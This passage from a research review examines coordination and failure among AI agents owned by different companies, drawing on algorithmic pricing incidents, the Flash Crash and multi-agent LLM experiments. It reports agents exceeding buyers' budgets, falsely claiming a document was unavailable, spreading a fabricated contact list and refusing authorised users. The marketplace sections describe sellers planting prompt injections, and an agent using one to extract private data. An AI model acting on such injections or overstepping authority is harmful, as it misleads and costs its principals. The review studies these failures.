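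American cities had courts and police, but the purchasing agent and the broker's agent may share only a technical standard. Independent identity registries could still work well together, but the theory gives little reason to expect this if no one can settle disputes between them or penalise a dishonest registry. The evidence from governments is also thin. The Ostrom Workshop's *Understanding the difficulties investigating polycentric governance* notes that rigorous studies of the causes or effects of polycentric governance remain rare sixty years after the 1961 paper.

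### When only the joint result is visible

Verified identities and honest records don't help much if no one can tell who contributed what. Suppose the firm and a supplier run a joint project through their agents. Each company can spend 60 on checking its agent's work, which adds 100 to the project's income. If both do, they share 200 and are together 80 better off after costs. If only one does, they share 100, and neither can prove which company failed to check.

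To discourage skimping, a contract has to make each company's share of the 100 at least 60 lower than its share of the 200. Together the companies can then receive at most 80 of the 100, and the other 20 has to go to someone else. If the contract always divides everything between the two companies, at least one of them gains by skimping.

Holmstrom's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) established the general result, as summarised by Rasmusen (1987), that no contract that always shares out a team's whole output among its members can lead them all to put in the efficient amount of effort. Holmstrom concluded that a team needs a principal who can run a scheme that doesn't pay everything out. Rasmusen found that a contract that does pay everything out can still work if members dislike risk, because it can threaten them with large random losses. This exception probably matters less for big operators,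 which can spread such losses over thousands of deals.

Operators can save money on testing, human review or a better model, even though their agents don't save effort for their own benefit. A single operator can often avoid this problem by logging what each agent does, which is harder for two companies with separate records. Larger teams may do worse. *Teams and Tournaments in Relational Contracts* (Kvaløy and Olsen, 2013) found that when a principal sees only total output, a team becomes less efficient as it grows, unless its members' results tend to move in opposite directions. Agents built on the same model are less likely to meet that exception because they are more likely to fail together.

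*Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (Garicano, Meirowitz and Rayo, 2017) shows that team members in a continuing relationship can reach the best outcome without an outsider if their private information is about how work turns into output. If each member privately knows its own cost of effort, they still need an outsider to absorb the difference. Companies that keep the cost of running their agents secret seem closer to the second case.

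A marketplace could be that outsider by taking a deposit from both companies and keeping part of it when an order fails. But it would then make money from failed orders, and the companies would need some assurance that it wasn't causing them.

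## Earlier automated systems that linked rival firms

Companies were running programs that reacted to their rivals' programs long before language models, and some of the results are documented. Most of these programs did one job, such as setting a price or selling shares. These cases are useful evidence because the firms had separate interests, had real money at stake and could not inspect each other's software.

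### A book priced at $23.7 million

In the spring of 2011, a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54, but the two new copies each cost more than $1.7 million. Eisen describes in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* how he followed the prices and worked out the rules that set them.

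Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival. Eisen guesses that bordeebook didn't own a copy and planned to buy profnath's if an order came in, so it had to charge more than profnath.

Together, the rules multiplied both prices by about 1.268 (0.9983 × 1.270589) each round. At that rate, a $100 book would cost about $1,080 after 10 rounds and $125,000 after 30, and would pass $1 million in round 39. The recorded prices fit this rate. Eisen saw bordeebook's copy at $3,536,675.57, and eight more rounds bring it to the peak he recorded on 18 April, $23,698,655.93.

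Neither seller had chosen an extreme multiplier. Prices keep rising whenever the product of the two multipliers is above 1, so with profnath undercutting by 0.17%, any markup above roughly 0.17% would have caused the spiral. A seller who tested its own rule against a fixed price would have found nothing wrong, because its price would have changed once and then stayed the same.

On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. If the loop had started near those prices, it had run for about 51 rounds, or seven weeks, before anyone stepped in. Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, found that the price was back up to $237.19 on 23 April, which suggests that the sellers had corrected the prices but not the rules.

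A price cap set in either program, or by Amazon, which ran the marketplace, would have stopped the loop. The same kind of loop could form between language-model agents, since it requires only that each agent respond to the other, but it would be harder to diagnose. Eisen could work out the multipliers from public prices because the rules never changed, but Reid and colleagues note that a language model's output can change with small differences in the wording of its prompt. A language model has enough general knowledge to recognise $23 million as an absurd price for a textbook, but a firm would be unwise to rely on that instead of a cap.

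### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share and futures prices fell by more than 5% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The investigators were the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. Their staff report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), describes a feedback loop with many more participants than the one on Amazon.

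Investors were already worried about Greek debt when, at 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took 20 minutes, whereas the same company had earlier needed more than five hours to sell that many contracts using a mix of manual trading and programs that did consider price and time.

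High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, probably bought many of the first contracts. They rarely hold more than a few thousand, so they soon started selling too. This trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. With few other buyers left, the high-frequency traders bought contracts and resold them to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

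The fund's program worked as designed. It treated trading volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales, but the other firms' programs made that sign unreliable. A language-model agent could make a similar mistake if, for example, it treated a burst of enquiries from other agents as evidence of real demand.

At 2:45:28 p.m. the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's systems automatically stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and then began to rise.

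Many trading firms had built automatic pauses into their systems to give staff time to check what was happening. Each pause was prudent, but when many firms paused or withdrew together, some individual shares had almost no buyers. Orders to sell at any price were filled at placeholder bids as low as a penny, and some orders to buy went through at $100,000 a share. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 level. The exchanges and FINRA, the industry's self-regulator, cancelled those trades after the market closed.

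The exchange's pause stopped buyers and sellers at once, while the firms' separate pauses removed buyers and left sell orders in the market. An operator's off switch for its own agent works like one of those separate pauses. The engineering firm can safely halt its purchasing agent when prices look wrong, but if hundreds of firms do so in the same minute, the halts could disrupt the marketplace. Pausing everyone requires someone with authority over the whole venue, such as the marketplace.

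Pausing trading on one exchange may worsen problems on others. On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares while other exchanges carried on. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) records a disagreement about the effect. Some people thought the slowdown had diverted orders to venues with even fewer buyers, while others thought it had given buyers time to arrive.

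One crash can't prove that the five-second pause caused the recovery. The crash is also hard to attribute to one firm. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton concluded that there was "no one culprit" and pointed to the nervous market, the shortage of buyers and the links between venues as well as the large sale (Chilton, 2010).

### Rebuilding the record, and building a permanent one

Prices recovered within minutes, but the final report took almost five months. No single record covered the whole day's trading, so SEC staff gathered data on more than 19 billion traded shares from exchanges, brokers and FINRA. Each exchange had its own rules for which details to log, how to name them and how to format the file. The exchanges' logs showed which broker had submitted an order but gave no details about the trader behind it, so staff had to ask the brokers, who might know the same trader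 by different names.

The CFTC ordered more than 40 large traders to explain their activity and had received over 307,000 files by the preliminary report. Staff from both agencies also interviewed traders and investors. This is the attribution problem from the server purchase on a much larger scale. The agencies could work through it only because they could legally demand records from nearly everyone involved.

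Regulators acted on the pauses first. By June 2010 the SEC had approved new circuit breakers for shares in the S&P 500. If a share's price moved 10% within five minutes, trading in it would stop for five minutes on every American exchange. This addressed the problem of one venue slowing down while the others continued. Older circuit breakers covered the whole market, but prices had not fallen far enough on 6 May to trigger them.

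The shared record of orders took longer. The SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2010) proposed that the exchanges and FINRA jointly build one system to follow orders across all their markets, because each one's existing system mostly covered only its own. The SEC approved the plan in 2016 and expected the system to cost about $55.8 million a year to run. According to Mondaq's *The CAT's Ninth Life*, the cost had passed $248 million by 2025, mainly because trading produced far more data than expected. Cuts reduced the 2026 budget to about $156 million.

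Governance was also a problem. The law required the system's 29 joint owners to manage it together, and in November 2026 the SEC proposed to take control of it. National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* reports that the SEC still considers the audit trail necessary but found that shared ownership made it hard to run. *SEC Urged To Adopt CAT To Fix Market Surveillance Tool* (Corso, 2026) reports that the exchanges had told the SEC they had "no realistic fallback".

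Privacy also limits such a record. The audit trail no longer collects personally identifiable information, according to SEC (2026). An audit trail for agents would face the same conflict, because it would have to trace actions to a principal, who may be a private person.

Some technical requirements would carry over directly. The SEC's rules, for example, require firms to synchronise their clocks, because investigators can't put events in order if the clocks differ. The content of the records would be harder to standardise. A share order has a price, a quantity and a time, so software can match it with another firm's entry. Two agents may reach a deal over forty messages of ordinary prose, and an investigator would have to work out which sentence committed the buyer.

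### Petrol stations in Germany

The book loop and the Flash Crash were easy to spot because the prices became absurd. Programs can also push prices up by a few cents and leave them there, which is much harder to detect.

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for this effect at German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stations have had to report every price change to the authorities since 2013, so the researchers had price histories for the whole country. They compared stations' margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices, before and after stations adopted the software.

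No public record showed which stations had done so. The researchers therefore inferred it from sudden changes in pricing behaviour. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the authors, describe four signs in an article with the same title:

- how many times a day the station changed its price
- how quickly it reacted to competitors
- how strongly it responded to changes in the price of crude oil
- how strongly it responded to local weather

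The researchers counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed sharply within four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when vendors were promoting the software.

Stations that adopted the software might also have had better managers, who could have raised margins without it. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as a stand-in for a decision by the brand's headquarters. That decision makes a station more likely to adopt but shouldn't depend on who manages the station.

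By this method, adoption raised margins by about 15% on average, but stations with no local competitor gained nothing. In areas with two or three stations, margins did not rise when only some of them adopted. When all of them did, margins rose by almost 40% compared with areas where none had. If the software had only predicted demand better, it should have helped stations without competitors too, so the pattern suggests that it weakened competition.

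The size of the effect is less certain than the pattern. A new manager might also change a station's pricing in two ways within a month, and some stations may have used the software without any sharp change. In an earlier draft of the same paper, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) used three signs instead of four, counted about 30% of stations as adopters and estimated an average gain of 9%. The stand-in for headquarters' decisions could also mislead if a brand changed its pricing policy in another way at the same time, although a general price rise should then have shown up at stations without competitors.

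How the programs raised margins is also unclear. In the 2021 draft, margins began to rise only about a year after every station in a market had adopted a program. Stations in those markets became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a rise. This pattern would fit programs that learned from experience that undercutting gains nothing. But Clark and Ershov point out that no one observed which program each station used, and Harrington (2024) notes that German stations widely adopted software from one vendor, a2i Systems. If competing stations shared a vendor, its software could have coordinated their prices using data from all of them. Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence that any vendor or petrol brand behaved anticompetitively.

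The possibility of a common vendor matters for AI agents because competing companies often build them on the same few language models. The petrol software is less useful as a guide to how agents learn, because it kept adjusting to the results of its own prices, while a language model usually stays the same between tasks and adapts through notes or instructions. A later section covers experiments in which language models set prices. These can test whether high prices emerge without that kind of training.

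The German reporting rule gave the researchers a view of the whole market that no station had an interest in providing, but it also let each station's software track rivals' prices constantly, which a program must be able to do to punish price cuts. A marketplace that wants to detect collusion between agents might do better to collect detailed price data itself than to publish all of it immediately.

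### Certificates for websites

Shared infrastructure can work well when it does a narrow job. For example, Let's Encrypt issues free website certificates, which let a browser confirm that it has reached whoever controls a domain name and help to encrypt the connection. Before Let's Encrypt opened in 2015, a site's owner usually had to buy a certificate and install it by hand. There is no equivalent service for agent identities.

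With Let's Encrypt, software on the website requests a certificate and receives a random value. It then publishes a response based on that value at an agreed address on the site, which only someone who controls the site can do. Let's Encrypt checks the response and issues the certificate, which the software renews regularly without human help. Browser makers added pressure to encrypt by marking unencrypted sites as not secure.

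A similar service could give agents identities at almost no cost, and the companies would not have to trust each other or share business data. But a certificate proves only control of a domain. A broker can register a hundred domains and get a certificate for each, so the system does not prevent Sybil attacks. It also relies on domain names, which a central system already kept unique. An operator could tie its agents to its own domain, but that wouldn't show which copy of an agent had acted or what its principal had authorised.

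### Banks that pool what they know about fraud

Like firms whose agents meet in a marketplace, each bank sees only its own part of a transaction. A criminal can move money through several banks so that no single step looks suspicious. Dave and Santhanagopalan (2024), of Google Cloud, identify this as a weakness of fraud detection that relies on one bank's data.

Swift, a member-owned cooperative that carries payment messages between more than 11,500 institutions, tested two ways around this with 13 banks. Swift (2025) reports that in one experiment, banks used privacy-protecting technology to check intelligence about suspicious accounts across borders in real time. The other used federated learning, which trains a shared model at each bank, in turn or in parallel, and combines the results without moving customer records. After training on ten million artificial transactions, the shared model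 was twice as effective at identifying known frauds as a model trained on one bank's data.

The result supports the idea that several institutions can detect more fraud together without opening their records to each other. It doesn't show how much real fraud the system would catch, because the transactions were artificial and Swift's announcement gives neither the underlying detection rates nor the number of honest payments the model wrongly flagged. A system that catches twice as much fraud but blocks many more honest customers might not be worth using. Swift planned a second phase with real transactions.

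Unlike sellers who profit from their agents' high prices, banks had good reasons to cooperate, since fraud costs all of them money and Swift already connected them. A shared system for monitoring agents would also be harder to train. Banks have years of confirmed fraud cases in a fairly standard format, whereas few companies have collected examples of harmful exchanges between agents, and an exchange that is harmless in one negotiation may be a breach of authority in another.

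## Experiments where one operator runs every agent

Petrol stations and trading firms could not inspect each other's software, which made their failures hard to explain. In most experiments with teams of language-model agents, one research team runs every agent, keeps the logs and can repeat runs. These experiments provide a baseline for the other two settings because their failures can't be caused by a boundary between companies. Several of the best-known experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

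### How teams of agents fail

Many later studies build on a list of failures called MAST, which Mert Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. They read the records of more than 200 runs from seven software frameworks for building teams of agents and sorted what went wrong into 14 types. According to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the types fall into three groups:

- **Specification (41.77% of failures):** for example, an agent departs from its task or role, or repeats steps.
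- **Miscoordination between agents (36.94%):** for example, an agent ignores what another has told it, or guesses when it should ask.
- **Verification (21.30%):** for example, the team stops too early or checks its result badly.

These are shares of the recorded failures, so they don't mean that 37% of runs failed because of miscoordination. They suggest that a single operator could prevent many failures by writing better instructions. This would help less in a marketplace, where nobody writes the instructions for both sides.

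*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a more recent case of poor checking. Agents working in sequence committed to a confident probability, although the later agents never checked whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In another case, agents criticised each other's estimates, and the pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view.

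*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 2,500 runs with models such as Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6. Each agent had its own principal and private files, but in many tasks the agents shared a goal, as colleagues in one firm would. The study found no run in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. Checks happened only when the procedure required them, for instance when a release process compared two results and rejected a mismatch.

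The agents also failed to ask for help. In one legal task, the lead agent stated that an expert's report was "not provided", although another agent in its directory had the report and would have received a request for it. The researchers labelled the runs partly with software, so they may have missed some failures. They make no claim about how often each type occurs.

### Errors that pass down the line

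If agents rarely check each other unprompted, an operator can assign one of them to do it. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) tested a chain of three agents: a planner that proposed an answer, an executor that worked through the question with that answer in hand, and a critic that reviewed the result. Barrak ran eight combinations of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 673 multiple-choice questions covering programming, logic and school exam subjects. The correct answers were known, so Barrak could record whether each agent corrected a wrong answer or made a right one wrong.

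The planner mattered most. On the exam questions, GPT-4o's plans were wrong 40.5% of the time and Gemini's 7.4%. Reid and colleagues found that executors and critics later fixed only about 1% to 10% of the early errors.

The results don't support that conclusion, because the repair rates appear to be shares of all questions, including those the planner had already answered correctly. In the two chains where GPT-4o was the planner, it gave 213 wrong answers to exam questions, but only about 84 final answers were wrong, so the later agents must have corrected at least 60% of the planner's errors.

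They did much worse on logic questions. GPT-4o's plans were wrong 28.6% of the time, and adding two more copies of GPT-4o after the planner left the error rate unchanged. With Claude as executor and Gemini as critic instead, it fell to 19.4%. But Gemini got only 15.6% wrong when it worked alone, so an operator would have done better using Gemini by itself.

Barrak also compared loose handoffs with structured ones, in which each agent had to pass on its work in a fixed, validated format. Structured handoffs raised the accuracy of an all-Claude chain from 61% to 98% on programming questions, but no combination gained more than four percentage points on logic questions. The structured chains cost about two to three times as much as a single model.

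### Agents that make the same mistakes

A second agent is a useful check only if it makes different mistakes from the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined this with more than 350 models, 71 of which had answered the same set of four-choice questions. When two of those 71 both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, averaged across all pairs, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random.

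The 60% figure does not cover all 350 models, though it is sometimes quoted as if it did. In the larger collection, 349 models answered questions with up to ten choices. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same answer 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. At either rate, an operator that compares two agents' answers and investigates only when they differ would miss many of the cases in which both are wrong.

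Buying models from different developers does less to prevent similar errors than it might seem. Models from the same developer made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different developers. If that trend continues, the benefit of mixing developers will shrink as models improve.

Shared errors also distort evaluation. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake itself. The engineering firm could have the same problem if it used one model to grade a purchasing agent built on a similar model.

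Companies can be exposed to the same errors without connecting their agents. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants received no interview, compared with fewer than 1% if the firms had ranked them at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, so shared errors may not explain the whole gap.

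Flawed tests probably account for part of the agreement too. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same "wrong" answer, which the paper attributes to a flawed test.

Agents that talk to each other can also converge because language models tend to go along with the apparent majority. Reid and colleagues suggest having each agent answer before it sees the others' answers and varying who speaks first. They also suggest mixing models, but this may not always prevent errors from spreading. In the AI Village, a public experiment, a fabricated contact list spread among agents running models from several companies.

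### One agent that serves several people

Even a single agent can be hard to govern if several people give it instructions, as the employees who share the purchasing agent do. Chat interfaces generally put everything people write under one "user" role, so the model has to work out from the text who asked for what.

*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on simulated office work. In one task, the agent received instructions from several people and had to prioritise the more senior person's when the instructions conflicted. GPT-5.6-Sol carried out 94.2% of instructions correctly when they were compatible and 86.8% when they conflicted.

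In another task, colleagues tried to talk the agent into disclosing confidential information, such as salaries. The agent had to refuse them but still answer people who were entitled to know. A third task was to find a meeting time that suited everyone. The table shows how three recent models did on these two tasks, with privacy and usefulness scored out of 100.

| Model | Kept information from unauthorised people | Helped authorised people | Scheduled a valid meeting |
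|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1% |

GPT-5.6-Sol leaked almost nothing, but largely because it also refused to answer many people who had a right to an answer. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 in the tenth. An operator that tested its agent only with single questions would have missed most of that decline.

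Yang and colleagues recommend checking permissions outside the model, which a single operator can arrange. But their own trials of such checks gave mixed results, so the checks need testing too. A language model played the staff in the experiment, and the meeting scores changed when a different model played them.

### Tracing a failure with the logs in hand

After a failure, an operator needs to know which agent to fix. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts labelled the decisive step in each failure, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success. The labelling took them about 84 hours in total, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

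Zhang and colleagues then gave GPT-4o the same logs and tested several ways of having it find the agent and step that caused the failure. It named the right agent most often, 53.5% of the time, when it read the whole log at once. It found the decisive step most often when it read one step at a time, but still only 14.2% of the time. Random guesses would have been right about 21% of the time for the agent and 12% for the step. On the longest logs, which ran from 93 to 130 steps, accuracy in finding the step fell almost to zero.

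The overall pattern was easier to identify. In the one system with enough failures to compare, every method correctly identified the agent most often at fault. An operator could use that finding to decide which agent to improve, even if it couldn't explain any particular failure. The finding would be much less useful in a dispute between two companies, which is usually about one order.

GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may trace failures better. Work in 2026 has also questioned how researchers set the task:

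- *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that one label per failure is too simple, because people can reasonably attribute the same failure to different steps.
- *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a broken test or a missing permission can make a correct action look wrong. Investigators should rule that out before blaming an agent, and should record the cause as unresolved if the evidence fits several explanations.
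- *MAESTRO* (2026) found that failed runs often finish without an error message, and that language models given identical evidence can disagree about the cause.

Researchers were still proposing new tracing methods in October and November 2026, among them *ReCast* (2026) and *CoLFA* (2026).

### From complete records to partial ones

If tracing a failure is difficult with one operator's logs, it should be harder when two companies each hold part of the record. This is an extrapolation, because none of these studies measured how splitting a log between organisations affects accuracy.

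The closest test is *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), which points out that earlier collections of failures recorded agents' outputs but not the inputs and context they worked from. So even the logs in the study by Zhang and colleagues were less complete than an operator's own could be. Adding the missing material improved tracing accuracy by up to 76%.

The engineering firm's view of the supplier's agent is similar to those output-only logs, because the firm has the messages but not the instructions or data behind them. The comparison is imperfect, since the firm would still have full records for its own agent, and the supplier might withhold or edit its records. The experiment therefore supports the direction of the extrapolation but can't show how large the effect would be.

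To decide who pays for the wrong servers, two companies may only need to know which side made the mistake, not the step where it happened. GPT-4o was much better at identifying the agent than the step. A shared record of the final terms could sometimes be enough to show which side was wrong, without either company's internal logs.

A harder problem is that the two companies may not agree that anything failed. The definition of a decisive step only works if the whole system has one goal, which it either reached or missed. But a high price is a failure for the buyer and a success for the supplier, so an investigator would first have to decide whose goal, or which agreed rule, to judge the outcome by.

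Separate owners also bring failures that single-operator experiments can't reveal. Shekkizhar and colleagues compared their 20 failure types with MAST and found no counterpart for seven. In one, two parties file conflicting records of the same event. In another, an agent says a document is unavailable, but a different agent that it never contacted has it. The researchers could tell such a mistake from a deliberate lie only by checking what had happened inside each agent's environment.

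## Experiments with agents of different owners in a shared market

Researchers can give each agent in an experiment its own principal, budget and private information without involving several companies. One team runs all the agents, so it can repeat the same market with a different model or rule. Most of the principals in these experiments are invented, and the real ones, in two trials at Anthropic, all work for the same employer.

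### Choosing between sellers

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft where customers' agents buy from businesses' agents. One customer, for example, wants a plate of crispy flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searches a directory, questions the restaurants' agents and pays for one of the offers it receives. The larger of two versions had 100 customers and 300 businesses. They also tried a market for contractors. They ran each experiment five times.

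Under the scoring rules, an order had value only if it included every dish and amenity the customer wanted, and that value was twice the average price of the dishes. If the dishes cost $20 on average, a suitable order at $18 earned the customer $22, while an unsuitable one at $15 lost the customer $15.

Asking questions helped the agents. Even with an ordinary keyword search, the commercial models did better than simply picking the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes, with no way to check its amenities. When the search always returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result.

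Longer lists of search results led to worse choices. When the number of results rose from three to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (running with minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this didn't improve its choices.

One likely reason is that the agents tended to accept whichever offer arrived first. Every model chose the first offer at least 60% of the time, and GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so every time in some conditions, without waiting to compare it with another. If the offers are equally good, this costs the customer nothing, so the selection rates don't show how much money the habit would lose. But they do suggest that sellers would compete on response speed. A supplier whose agent replies within a second could win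 the engineering firm's server order from a cheaper supplier whose agent takes a minute. The firm could try to prevent this with a rule, enforced outside the model, that its agent can't buy until it has three quotes.

In another experiment, some businesses added manipulative text to their descriptions. They claimed fake awards, invented reviews, warned that rivals' food was contaminated or used prompt injections that told agents to choose them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics. With GPT-4o and two small open models, the prompt injections often redirected every payment to the manipulative business. Fake credentials and reviews also worked well on the two small models.

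Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the hardest model to trick and one of the quickest to take the first offer. A firm that tests its purchasing agent only against attacks could miss that it accepts first offers too readily. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better on both counts.

### Bargaining between stronger and weaker models

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which AI agents traded employees' real belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees told Claude what they wanted to sell and buy, in interviews that took less than ten minutes. Each then had an agent with $100 to spend. The agents advertised, haggled and closed deals on Slack, the messaging service the company uses, without consulting anyone. One agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Altogether, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

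Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, its best model at the time, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of being represented by Opus or by Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. The same person bought a broken folding bike for $38 when Haiku represented its owner and for $65 when Opus did.

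The estimates cover only completed deals, so they may overstate Opus's bargaining skill if it was also better at finding good opportunities. They still show an advantage for Opus as both buyer and seller.

Participants rated the two models' deals as about equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents might not realise they are worse off. The evidence for this is weaker than for the price gap. Only 28 people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and when they ranked the results, 17 preferred Opus's and 11 preferred Haiku's. A real preference could easily go undetected in such a small group. Participants exchanged goods from only one of the all-Opus markets, so no one experienced the consequences of a deal Haiku had made.

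Companies that buy the same product repeatedly should find it easier to spot a weak agent, because they can compare the prices it pays with earlier ones. A marketplace could spot one even more easily by comparing what different participants' agents pay for the same product.

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had already found that some models did better than others in simulated consumer purchases, and Anthropic describes this conclusion as similar to its own. Some agents in the study also exceeded the buyer's budget or accepted unreasonable prices. A weak agent can therefore spend more than it was authorised to, as well as get a poor price, so the firm needs a spending limit that the agent can't override.

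Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was a more controlled sequel in which employees across six offices traded books. Researchers reran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. Half of the agents had orders to be ruthless, while the rest also had to try to make sure everyone got a book. Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* puts the number of participants at 201 and reports that, on a scale from 0 to 1, ruthless agents scored 0.02 points higher than cooperative ones, but agents running on Opus scored 0.12 points higher than those on Haiku.

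Those scores used Claude's ranking of the books for each person, which was only a rough guide to what people wanted. After a five-minute chat, the agents' rankings matched their principals' on 61% of pairs of books, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic found that the market fell short mainly because agents lacked information about the people they represented, and less because of how they traded. The engineering firm could have the same problem, since a better negotiator doesn't help much if the buyer never mentioned how much memory the servers need.

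Instructions may matter more in other kinds of negotiation. Michelle Vaccaro, now at Harvard Business School, analysed more than 180,000 negotiations between agents in a competition at MIT, over matters such as job contracts and leases. Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön* reports that warm, empathetic agents consistently did better than cold, ruthless ones. According to Clubic, one of the most successful agents used prompt injection to make the other agent reveal private information.

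A firm choosing between a better model and more carefully worded instructions should probably pay for the model first. But the direct comparison comes from one company's models trading inexpensive items among colleagues, and instructions for negotiating a procurement contract can specify much more.

### How much to tell the other side

In September 2026, Harvard Business Review reported on a simulation in which agents looked for business partners on behalf of companies. The researchers varied four things:

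- how much commercially relevant information the companies disclosed
- how much the agents could decide for themselves
- whether agents could see signals of each other's reputation
- how strictly a protocol structured their conversations

Only disclosure helped consistently. Visible reputations made agents more likely to engage with a counterparty and propose an exploratory meeting. Extra authority helped mainly when an agent had to move from evaluating a deal to committing to it. This partly follows from the setup, since an agent that needs approval can't commit as easily. The article gives the direction of these effects but not their size, and it doesn't name the models, so it is of little use for predicting how a particular agent would behave.

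*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) suggests that disclosure is less reliable. The researchers tested ten models in three kinds of market, usually with copies of the same model on every side and instructions to maximise their own gains. In one, two agents bartered two kinds of goods. In another, three buyers and three sellers each submitted a single sealed price. The researchers compared markets where agents knew only how others ranked the goods, or the order of buyers' values and sellers' costs, with markets where they knew the exact figures. The table gives agents' gains as a share of the maximum possible.

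| Market | Model | Rankings only | Exact values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barter | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Barter | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| Barter | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Auction | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

Exact values help agents find good trades, but they also show each agent how much more it can demand. In one barter between two copies of Claude Sonnet 5, the agents knew only each other's rankings and swapped two units for two, which produced the largest possible joint gain. With exact values, the first agent gave one unit and received two. This increased its own gain but cut the joint gain to 75% of the maximum, because the unit it kept was worth more to the other agent. (Claude Sonnet 5 still did better with exact values on average.)

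In the auctions, the right buyers and sellers were nearly always matched with each other. But with exact values, sellers asked for more and most models' buyers offered less, so many pairs that could have profited from trading did not trade.

The third market was a negotiation over a single item that costs the seller *c* and is worth *v* to the buyer. At price *p*, the researchers scored the deal as

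4(v − p)(p − c)/(v − c)².

A negotiation scores 1 if the buyer and seller split the gains evenly and 0 if they make no deal. If the item costs the seller 40 and is worth 80 to the buyer, a price of 60 scores 1, while a price of 78 scores only 0.19. When GPT-5.1's agents could exchange four messages, telling them the seller's exact cost and the buyer's exact value, instead of only whether a profitable price existed, raised the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 70% to 93%. But the average score of those deals fell from 0.84 to 0.24.

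That may explain much of the apparent disagreement with the simulation in Harvard Business Review, which measured whether exchanges moved forward. The kind of information also matters. The engineering firm can safely tell a supplier's agent how much memory its servers need and when it needs them, but not necessarily the most it would pay.

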